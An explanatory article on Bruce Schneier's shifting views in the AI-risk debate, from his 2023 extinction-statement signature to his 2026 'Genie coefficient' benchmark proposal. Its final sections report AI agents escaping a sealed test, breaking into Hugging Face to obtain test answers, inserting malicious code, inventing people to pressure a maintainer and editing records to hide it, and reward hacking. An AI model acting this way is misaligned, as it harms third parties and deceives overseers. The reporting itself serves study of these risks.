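# Bruce Schneier between the AI ethics and existential-risk camps, and his critics

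## The 2023 extinction statement and why he signed it

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist. He began as a cryptographer, designing the Blowfish cipher in 1993 and writing the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. He later turned to explaining computer security and surveillance to general readers. He has published more than a dozen books, and over 250,000 people read his newsletter and blog, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*. He lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and, according to the Vector Institute's *Bruce Schneier*, at the University of Toronto's Munk School.

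Schneier's views on AI fit neither the AI ethics camp nor the existential-risk camp, the two groups that dominated the argument about AI's dangers in 2023. In May of that year, he signed a public warning about human extinction from AI. Two days after its release, he wrote that he did not think AI posed such a risk. He has since argued that the main danger is concentrated corporate and political power, and that governments should build their own AI.

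People in the existential-risk camp treat preventing extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, as a leading priority. Many call their field AI safety. In March 2023, some of them signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Others asked for new institutions and for international cooperation like what governments had achieved on nuclear weapons.

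The AI ethics camp gives priority to the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Its members wanted regulators to deal with the systems already in use, and they distrusted the companies offering to help write the rules. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial from that summer which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". People never divided neatly into two camps. Price, a philosopher who had been academic director of two Cambridge centres concerned with AI and existential risk, saw no reason to choose between present and future dangers. Schneier himself soon counted three factions in *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023).

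### The sentence and its signatories

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a signed, one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, reported that more than 350 people had signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The company executives' support was new, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) pointed out, because they had not signed the March letter,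 which asked for much more. Other signatories from computer security besides Schneier included the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the security researcher Dawn Song. The Center listed Schneier under "Other Notable Figures", separately from the AI scientists.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, did not want a long list of proposed interventions because, in his words as repeated by Columbia Journalism Review, "it dilutes the message". In the preamble, the organisers explain that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". Signatories therefore did not have to accept any policy, timetable or account of how the extinction would come about.

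### What Schneier thought he was signing

Schneier was surprised by the headlines. On 1 June, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he quoted two of them, from the New York Times and the BBC, both about extinction, and explained what he had meant. He put the risk from AI on a level with nuclear war and pandemics, serious but "not something to panic over", and had read the statement as making that comparison. In a talk that spring at the RSA Conference, a security industry gathering, he had argued that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of governance, and had listed AI with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and nuclear weapons as technologies whose misuse could be catastrophic. With that list in mind, he reasoned that the world could surely put as much effort into AI as into future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction"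 rather than the comparison, and told himself to stop signing group statements.

In the post, Schneier does accept that people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, because these systems act on the world physically and are open to "class breaks". A class break is a security failure in which one flaw defeats every system of a kind. A burglar who picks a lock has opened only one door, but an attacker who finds a flaw in a car model's software can, in principle, attack every car that runs it, all at once and from a distance. The total harm depends on what each system can physically do and how many fail together. A human attacker and a shared bug are enough to cause such a failure, even if the AI has no aims of its own. This security engineer's idea of catastrophe explains how someone can put AI beside pandemics without believing in runaway machines. Schneier offers no argument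 about where the damage would stop, leaving the reader to assume that it would stop well short of extinction.

He supported this with a passage from his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he treated fear of AI as "a mirror of our own society" more than a forecast. He described AI as the culmination of older technologies, such as machine learning algorithms and automation, and argued that these already carry most of the security risk. Driverless cars worried him, but he thought most of their risks already existed in internet-connected cars with human drivers. He made the same point about robot soldiers and existing autonomous weapons. He also adopted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's expectation that new dangers will be visible well before they arrive. Schneier wrote this before ChatGPT existed and reprinted it unchanged in 2023.

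### The rebuttal he endorsed

Schneier spends most of the rest of the post agreeing with an essay published the same day as the statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believe that current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they write, the executives among them should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should be calling for the systems' elimination. But they think it more likely that most signatories expect runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. In that case, they argue, harms already under way deserve more weight, and public discussion should focus on what to do rather than what to fear, including whether a democratic majority wants such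 systems at all.

Lazar and colleagues also argue in the essay that a "rogue human" with an AI's help is likely to do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner. They add that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the executives who signed the statement are best placed to do this.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a signatory has no firm view about when dangerous AI will arrive, but thinks institutions should come early because they take years to build. Hendrycks made roughly that case in the press release, arguing that few people had pandemics in mind before COVID-19 and that it was not too soon to set up guardrails. Someone who reasons like this need neither close the data centres nor wait for the scientific advance.

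Within two days of signing the statement, Schneier recommended an argument against it by Lazar and colleagues. He quoted their claim that most signatories think runaway AI is some way off, and their conclusion that urgent harms should get more weight, and wrote that he agreed with both. He did not quote their sentence saying they "are not convinced that mitigating this risk is a global priority", which contradicts the statement.

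### Whether his reading fits the wording

Schneier's reading does not fit the statement's wording well. The signatories want to mitigate "the risk of extinction from AI", a phrase that assumes there is such a risk. Someone who thinks there is none cannot sensibly think that reducing it should be a priority. Schneier's reading works only if "AI risk" replaces "the risk of extinction from AI", and he seems to have made that substitution as he read.

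The mistake is easy to understand, though. The title, *Statement on AI Risk*, does not mention extinction, and few people expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to kill everyone. On LessWrong, a forum where many in the existential-risk camp write, one participant in the thread *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that nuclear war cannot cause extinction and so does not belong alongside AI. Hendrycks also came close to Schneier's reading when he asked for "the same level of effort" on AI as on nuclear war. But the heading he and his colleagues put on their press release was about extinction, and the newspapers that surprised Schneier had summarised the statement fairly.

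Schneier can consistently believe that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war and that it will not wipe out humanity, provided he thinks pandemics and nuclear war will not either. Anyone who believes that a nuclear war might finish the species could not call AI a "similar" risk without qualification. His signature, however, does not fit with his beliefs, as he more or less said himself.

He could have defended signing differently, using Price's rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the tolerable risk from a technology that might end the species. By that rule, a person could think extinction from AI very unlikely and still sign in good faith. Schneier did not make this argument, and he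 gave no probability. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction" might mean one chance in a thousand or one in a billion, and under Price's rule the difference matters a great deal. Price was arguing against *Nature* and does not mention Schneier.

### How others took it

A LessWrong user soon reported that Schneier had posted "something like a retraction". That description is fair if it means he retracted only his assent to the word "extinction". Another participant in the thread had celebrated the statement because none of its 350 signatories could later deny having said that AI might cause extinction. Schneier came close to denying it within two days. In a later edit, the participant conceded that signatories "retain ways of backing out".

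Someone replying to the comment about the retraction called the case a good example of what was wrong with petitions and asked for a survey instead. A fuller version of the proposal in the thread came from a commenter who doubted that the signatories agreed on what "risk of extinction" meant, having heard people use it for deepfakes, designer pathogens and algorithmic bias. The commenter suggested listing each danger and asking all the signatories to rate its probability. There were grounds for the doubt, since Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who also signed, talked to NPR (2023) about threats ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe. A professor of AI likewise wrote in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen* that the drafters should have been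 more specific, since their wording was bound to cause alarm. A survey would have recorded Schneier's position accurately, with a substantial figure for physical catastrophe and presumably a tiny one for extinction, but it would have made a weaker headline. Another commenter in the thread observed that more people will sign a statement if it contains less.

Critics also objected to his fallback, the comparison itself. In a tweet reproduced in Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war?*, the Australian professor Tim Miller objected that the world had just had a pandemic and that nuclear weapons were ready for use, while the most powerful AI of the day predicted sequences of words. Under Schneier's post, a reader calling himself Impossibly Stupid argued that machine learning is a broad tool, whereas pandemics and nuclear war are specific threats that arise from other tools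 such as medicine and physics. That objection applies more to Schneier than to most signatories, because he had grouped the three by how seriously to take them and had not said what the AI threat consists of beyond physical reach and class breaks. He did not join the comment discussion in its first four days.

Writers in the AI ethics camp attacked the signatories as a group. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Goudarzi (2023) cited the tweet in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, quoted in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), said that extinction interests elites because it would affect them too, and that lesser harms to marginalised people "don't get signatures like this".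 Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher, asked in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* why something had to count as an existential risk to matter. None of them named Schneier in these remarks. Timnit Gebru, another prominent critic of the existential-risk camp, has made no known comment on his signature. Schneier himself recommended the sociologist Kieran Healy to readers as "good on the statement".

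Schneier was not running an AI company, so the charge of self-interest does not apply to him. The charge of distraction applies at least a little, because his name was part of the headline, whatever he meant by signing. People disagree about how much harm the headline did. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects complaints like Bender's and argues that talk of extinction probably did not draw attention away from present harms.

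Schneier did not ask in his post for his name to be taken off the list. The Center for AI Safety still listed him in October 2024, sixteen months later, as a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School. The version of the page online in January 2026 shows only about fifty names. His is missing, but so is Niekum's, so its absence is not evidence that he withdrew.

Schneier broke his resolution about group statements five months later, on 31 October 2023, when he signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a letter in favour of open and transparent AI development. He was the tenth signatory, seven places below Raji. The signatories described their perspectives as "different, and sometimes divergent".

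## The 2023 essay dividing the AI debate into three factions

The New York Times published *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* on 28 September 2023, four months after Schneier signed the extinction statement. He wrote the essay, a guide to the people arguing about AI, with Nathan Sanders, a data scientist and his regular co-author. Schneier and Sanders advise readers to look past what each group says about the technology and ask what it wants from society, because they think the debate is also about power, resources and who should be held accountable.

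### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

The doomsayers fear that a superintelligent AI will kill or enslave everyone. The term is a less friendly name for the existential-risk camp, which Schneier and Sanders also call "the A.I. safety people". They list Hinton and Bengio among them, but don't mention that Schneier had signed the same statement as both men. In their account, the doomsayers mostly gain influence. Scientists who spent years battling sceptics now seem "deeply invested" in the idea that their creations have no limits, and a wealthy tech elite gets to steer the conversation. Some of that elite follow longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

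The reformers are the AI ethics camp, and they worry about harms already happening: legal systems that disproportionately punish people of colour, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and low-paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. Schneier and Sanders name Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the writer Cathy O'Neil, among others. The only gain Schneier and Sanders report for this group is the attention of regulators.

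The warriors warn of national security threats, such as terrorists with technologies of mass destruction or America losing an arms race to China. Schneier and Sanders accept that some warriors are sincere but think others want money. The rules that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were requesting would be expensive to follow, which would hurt start-ups more than their own companies. A technology that the military needs is also easier to shield from oversight and limits on profit.

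The essay sides openly with the reformers, whose concerns it calls "well documented and urgent". It concedes to the doomsayers that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios "out of hand" and that a civilisation can work on more than one problem at a time. But it calls the doomsayers' hype "a misguided bet with our future", repeats Brooks's expectation that the dangers will be visible in time, and warns against letting them "strategically distract from more immediate concerns".

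Some people, including Schneier himself, fit badly into these groups. He and Sanders list the idea that AI might "pose a risk on par with nukes" among the doomsayers' beliefs, but he had written something close to that on his own blog in June. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recall in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Hinton had left Google that spring, mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, because he was worried about what its AI systems might do. That does not fit well with the idea that he was defending his life's work. A commenter on an earlier LessWrong post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, had described Bengio as fairly worried about both extinction and concentrated power.

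That post also divided the debate into three groups, but they were doomers, realists and "boosters", who mainly fear missing out on AI's benefits. A later Harvard event, the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, used much the same split. Schneier and Sanders have no booster group and put the investor Reid Hoffman, who wanted to accelerate AI, among the warriors. The number of factions seems to depend on what the person counting them wants to explain, and Schneier and Sanders wanted to explain motives. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the conflict between those worried about present harms and those worried about future ones as "identity-based". Schneier and Sanders's essay is likely to make the conflict more identity-based, because it tells readers to decode "who is speaking".

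### From fear of AI to fear of corporations

After describing the three factions, Schneier and Sanders make their main argument, citing the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang for the idea that fears of existential risk from AI are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. The standard example of such a risk is the paper clip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes all of Earth's resources because it is programmed to make paper clips. They report that Chiang sees this as a caricature of every start-up's business plan.

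They then turn to the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. AI researchers had started comparing language models with shoggoths, the artificial servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi reply that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries". Schneier and Sanders apply the idea to monopolistic platforms that exploit human labour and ingenuity for their own ends.

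Schneier and Sanders interpret the doomsayers' fear as fundamentally a fear of companies, so their remedy is to control companies. They ask for stronger enforcement of the rules that already limit corporate power, more transparency during development, legal liability, and a publicly run AI project to compete with the commercial ones.

The argument plausibly explains where the fear comes from, but people can fear something for a bad reason and still be right. Whether an AI could escape its makers' control depends on how the AI works. Comparing AI to companies may even support the doomsayers' case. If companies are this hard to restrain when they are made up of people and bound by law, a faster agent with no people inside it should be harder to restrain.

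A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on explaining why people fear AI. In a review of Maximilian Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*, the economist David Autor (2026) calls it "almost self-evidently correct" that the fundamental conflicts over AI are among humans with divergent interests. Someone could accept this and still worry about the machines themselves.

### The readers' objections

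No prominent member of either camp is known to have answered the essay in print. NLW, host of the podcast *The AI Breakdown*, read excerpts and discussed what the authors "might have missed", but his summary of the episode does not list his objections. The most detailed criticism came from a reader called Medo, who commented after Schneier reposted the essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, on 9 October. Medo thought many of its points "spot-on" but made three objections. Schneier does not seem to have replied.

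Medo first objected that worry about AI no longer depends on longtermism. It did when dangerous AI seemed far away, but by 2023 many forecasters expected human-level AI within ten years, and anyone who believes that has reason to worry without being a longtermist. Schneier and Sanders attribute longtermism to only "some" doomsayers, but they also say the whole faction "focuses on the far-off future", and Medo is right that this was out of date. Another commenter, Matt, answered that AI researchers had been promising since the 1960s that strong AI was ten years away.

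A third commenter, Ivo, made Medo's point more precisely, saying that the doomsayers worried about the period shortly after a superintelligence is built, whenever that happens, and that many of them now expected it well within this century, if not this decade.

Medo's second objection was to the claim that a "dogmatic long-termer" would sacrifice people's well-being today to prevent a prophesied extinction. Medo asked whether anyone would refuse to give up any well-being to prevent a catastrophe, given that societies accept such sacrifices to limit climate change. The word "dogmatic" narrows Schneier and Sanders's claim somewhat, but they name nobody who has proposed an unreasonable sacrifice and do not say how much would be too much. They also scold wealthy futurists for discounting climate change, so they presumably agree that some sacrifice is justified to prevent a catastrophe.

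Their example of such a futurist is weak. They write that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, is "widely believed" to have made dismissive noises about climate change. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) quotes a 2020 interview in which he said that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Phil Torres article* pointed out that this allows that it might be one. Tallinn was saying which disasters could end humanity, and a disaster can be terrible without doing that.

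The third objection was that the essay relied on guilt by association. To show that doomsayers are making a bad bet, Schneier and Sanders describe Elon Musk's reported wishes to encourage the cleverest people to have more children, to give the vote only to parents and to populate Mars. Medo asked what any of this had to do with AI risk. Musk's wishes are worthless as evidence about AI. They are somewhat relevant to the essay's other subject, who holds power and what they would do with it, but the paragraph doesn't separate the two subjects. A second reader, Daniel L Speyer, asked Schneier and Sanders to "stop engaging with the demographics and engage with the arguments", and an anonymous one observed that every popular idea has some bad followers. Both complaints are fair, because apart from Brooks's prediction, Schneier and Sanders give no reason to think that the doomsayers are wrong about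 what AI could do.

The word "doomsayers" is also somewhat misleading. A writer in the newsletter Slow Boring objected to the similar label "doomer", noting that few people with safety concerns say humanity is doomed and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

### Whether the reformers crave power

The reformers also have reason to object to the headline, which says all three factions crave power. The essay doesn't support that claim about them. Schneier and Sanders describe the reformers as people who often know what algorithmic discrimination feels like and want regulators to stop it, and they say they agree with the reformers. The headline is true of this faction only if wanting to influence policy counts as craving power, and that definition would also include anyone who writes opinion pieces.

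It is not known who chose the headline. Editors usually write headlines, and Schneier retitled the essay "AI Risks" on his blog, but he kept the newspaper's version in his website's archive.

A commenter called Tariq thought the essay was unfair in a different way. He objected that Schneier and Sanders mention Timnit Gebru only for her dismissal from Google and leave out Emily Bender, her co-author on the "stochastic parrots" paper about the dangers of large language models. He wanted more discussion of a possibility the paper raises, that these systems are much less useful than either doomsayers or enthusiasts believe. Schneier and Sanders do say that Google dismissed Gebru for pointing out the risks of ever-larger models, but they never ask whether the technology works as well as its makers claim.

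Some writers sympathetic to the AI ethics camp would reject the division into three factions. In *The real AI fight*, published on Pluralistic that November, Cory Doctorow followed the technology critic Molly White in arguing that doomers and accelerationists hold practically the same position, since both expect superintelligence, while people worried about actual harms are "about a million miles away". Doctorow was writing about the boardroom crisis at OpenAI and does not mention Schneier.

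### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Schneier and Sanders's warning about distraction was common in 2023, and researchers have since tested part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

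Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

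The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did seem distracted from immediate harms, rating their impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

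*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", though it complained that Hoes had announced the study with the phrase "sci-fi doom". The study is good evidence only that a few headlines do not make readers care less about bias or lost jobs. Schneier and Sanders worried instead that apocalyptic talk would "smother the momentum" for regulation, and a survey of the public cannot measure what legislators and funders do with their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

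Swoboda and colleagues examined the political side of the claim and found it largely unsupported. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They concede some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. They also rely partly on the Effective Altruism Forum post that had already reached the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Such a weak message is unlikely to crowd out the others, at least among voters.

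### Capitalism problems

By 2026, Schneier and Sanders had moved from sorting people into factions to sorting problems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) summarised their February argument that capitalism generates many of the harms attributed to AI. In July, Schneier told an interviewer in *Most AI Problems Are Really Capitalism Problems* (2026) that many people's complaints about AI "are actually not AI problems". Tech Policy Press published the full argument on 11 August as *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026).

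Their technological problems include AIs that mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks. Their capitalism problems include who benefits, who pays for the electricity and whether publishers lose content and revenue. They illustrate the difference with a doctor who gets an AI assistant. With the same software, the doctor could spend the time saved on patients, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Which happens depends on market incentives.

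Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows how hard it is to separate technology from markets. Schneier and Sanders class it as technological, but then explain that developers choose to train models to flatter users. They admit that markets and technology influence each other, but argue that society can make separate choices about each.

On policy, they oppose pausing AI research, moratoria on data centres and government screening of the most advanced models as technical fixes for a social problem. They think China's success with freely downloadable models shows that any pledge to scale back deployment is futile. They would rather make companies pay their energy and environmental costs, tax and redistribute the profits, enforce antitrust law and give corporations duties to people other than their majority shareholders.

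Much of this was already in the 2023 essay, including Chiang's idea, which they now quote directly, that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism." In 2023 they applied it to existential risk, but now they apply it to AI's problems in general and no longer discuss extinction. They also make much bolder claims about the technology. In 2023 they mocked doomsayers for seeing no limit to what AI could do, whereas in 2026 they expect that, if its abilities become part of everyday life and government, society will be as unrecognisable as the modern world would be to a preindustrial farmer. They still worry about distraction, but from a new source. In July 2026 they wrote in the Guardian that a focus on data centres "obscures" the concentration of power in AI companies.

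The doctor example works because the AI does what its owners want, so the only question is who owns it. The example does not address an AI that does something its owners did not want, which could happen to a public laboratory as easily as to a company. Schneier and Sanders touch on this problem only when they say AIs have become better at staying within their guardrails. Twelve days earlier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier had described how two of OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked another company.

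## The 2025 book endorsement and the AI agents that misbehaved in 2026

In June 2025, Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from the existential-risk camp by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building one.

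### Two versions of a blurb

Schneier called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI", and added that "both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments" and work for a future in which AI does more good than harm. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* includes both sentences, as does the book website's longer endorsements page, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The shorter page, *Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes only the first.

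The missing sentence acknowledges that a reader can reject the book's conclusion and still learn from it. Without it, Schneier seems to be another believer in that conclusion. The editors also cut a similar remark by Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, who said readers need not agree with the book's predictions. But the same page includes retired general Jack Shanahan's admission that he is sceptical about extinction, so the editors were probably saving space rather than hiding doubts.

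The blurb commits Schneier to the view that the authors are sober and that sceptics should understand their arguments, but neither version commits him to the claim in the title or to a ban. He had already written in June 2023 that AI was a risk worth taking seriously. In the factions essay, he and Sanders had accused the doomsayers of "hype" and told readers to look past what each group said about the technology, advice he dropped for this book at least.

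In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, one reader posted a table of Schneier's sceptical remarks from 2018 and 2023, compiled by OpenAI's o3 model. A long-time reader of his blog replied that these were the essays to cite, and that the endorsement was surprising because they would have called Schneier "scornful of concerns about x-risk [existential risk] or alignment". A member of the book's promotion team had also expected him to disagree strongly and decline, but the team sent him the manuscript because it chose most recipients by whether their endorsement would help.

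Others argued about how much the endorsements proved. One commenter called them "filtered evidence", since anyone can send a book to many famous people and print only the praise. Another answered that people in AI safety had often tried and failed to get endorsements like these, but agreed that the endorsements were very weak evidence that the book is right. The promotion team member said they had sent out few copies and heard few negative reactions, though some people who never answered may have disliked the book. MIRI reported that many officials had declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private, so the published endorsements also left out some favorable views.

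Another commenter doubted that the book would persuade more than a few of the sceptics who had already spoken on the subject. Schneier was one of those sceptics, and nothing he is known to have written since suggests that he now expects extinction. He is not known to have replied to the thread.

### What he wrote in 2021

Schneier's work from 2021 makes "scornful" hard to defend, though neither the table nor the long-time reader mentioned it. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, he predicted that AI systems would find and exploit loopholes in tax codes, financial rules and politics. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), his shorter version for Wired, explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. An AI looks for any solution that satisfies its stated goal, including ones its designers would have rejected. Researchers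 call this reward hacking. One robot vacuum cleaner, trained not to bump into things, learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

Schneier compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who asked Dionysus to let him turn everything he touched to gold, and starved. Midas had "programmed the wrong goal into the system". Schneier argued that more careful wording would not have saved him, because people never state every exception to what they want and a genie can always find one they missed.

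This is a standard argument for why AI alignment is difficult, and Schneier made it seriously. He was much less interested in the extreme version, in which a general AI destroys humanity. In the report, he said his scenarios needed neither runaway intelligence nor evil machines, and he called research on preventing that outcome "fascinating work" whose practical applications were "probably decades away". The LessWrong reader was therefore partly right about existential risk, which Schneier set aside as remote, but wrong about alignment.

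### The Genie coefficient

Five years later, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan turned the metaphor into a proposal for measuring AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions instead of only answering questions. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), they complain that the major benchmarks measure what AI can do and none measures whether it does what people mean. Their Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

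Schneier and Raghavan describe two forms of genie behaviour. A "Dionysus genie" takes a request too literally. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change your phone number. A "golem genie", named after the clay guardian of Prague in Jewish legend, achieves the right goal but does a lot of damage along the way. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers to improve your place in the queue. They exclude ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, and prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the AI into doing something it shouldn't.

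To test for this, they would put an agent in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse and a tempting shortcut that satisfies the words of the request but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. People would judge whether the agent had done what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. They would score the agent by its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also have to check that the agent does the job, since one that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. To find out which limits work, they would run the same model in different "harnesses", the software that controls a model's tools and freedom to act.

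Their proposed coefficient has no formula. It depends on what was reasonable, which judges may disagree about, whereas economists with the same list of incomes will calculate the same Gini coefficient. Schneier and Raghavan expect law, medicine and other fields to need separate tests, which makes their coefficient, so far, a plan for a family of benchmarks.

EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) argues that the plan is not new, since people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and that it targets the wrong fault. The real fault, it argues, is "unobserved authority". Anyone who gives an agent powerful tools and specifies only the result should not be surprised by its methods. A better benchmark would record whether the agent asks permission before a step with serious consequences. That would be easier to observe than a failure to grasp someone's meaning, but somebody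 must still decide which steps are serious, and that again requires a reasonable person's judgment. Schneier and Raghavan also partly answer the objection by proposing to test different limits on an agent's freedom and to require the ones that work.

Two commenters on Schneier's blog raised practical problems. Clive Robinson, a regular there, said that tempting an agent to misbehave was like leaving a curious toddler with a loaded gun in a safe. He also doubted that the sealed copy would stay sealed. Another reader expected AIs to detect when someone is testing them.

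### The summer of 2026

Robinson had a recent example. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, which the company was running with the safety filters off. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the models used previously unknown software flaws to move through OpenAI's network to a computer with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. Anthropic checked its own records and found similar break-ins.

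In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a third set of incidents, which Schneier quoted at length in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The Institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One run in twelve is a high rate, but it comes from a single hacking challenge and mostly from one model, so it cannot be applied to agents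 doing office work.

Schneier concluded from the Institute's published prompts that the models had found loopholes. He told Inside AI Policy that they had gone "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but had not broken an explicit prohibition (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). He said a better prompt might have prevented that particular deception, but no prompt could prevent every deception.

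Some observers suspected AI companies and safety advocates of staging "rogue" AI to win favourable regulation or publicity. Schneier thought OpenAI had tried to spin the affair as a success, but he rejected the larger theory, saying "there's no weird conspiracy theory going on around here." He had looked for the motives behind warnings about AI in 2023, but this time he did not accept the ones an interviewer suggested.

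### Going rogue or misaligned

By the end of September, Schneier was tired of headlines about AI "going rogue". In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he objected that the phrase "deflects the responsibility from the prompters", who are often the AI companies. He had used the phrase in the title of his own August post. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had made a similar argument about the Institute's tests in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had made the models but the operation was the Institute's own.

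Schneier is right that the press exaggerated, but he plays down the incidents too much. He quoted a report by the research firm Transluce in which OpenAI's agents probed a university library's website for security holes to get a photograph, then dismissed that set of stories with the words "no actual hacking". The probes failed. In an Australian case, he stressed that the file the agents took was public, though they had bypassed the site's anti-bot controls to get it. The harm was slight in both cases, but a Genie benchmark should catch unsanctioned shortcuts like these.

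An AI is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Genie behaviour fits that description, and Schneier and Raghavan themselves treat it as part of the alignment problem. Calling a model misaligned also need not deflect responsibility from the company that trained it and ran the test, just as admitting that a dog bites does not shift responsibility from the owner to the dog.

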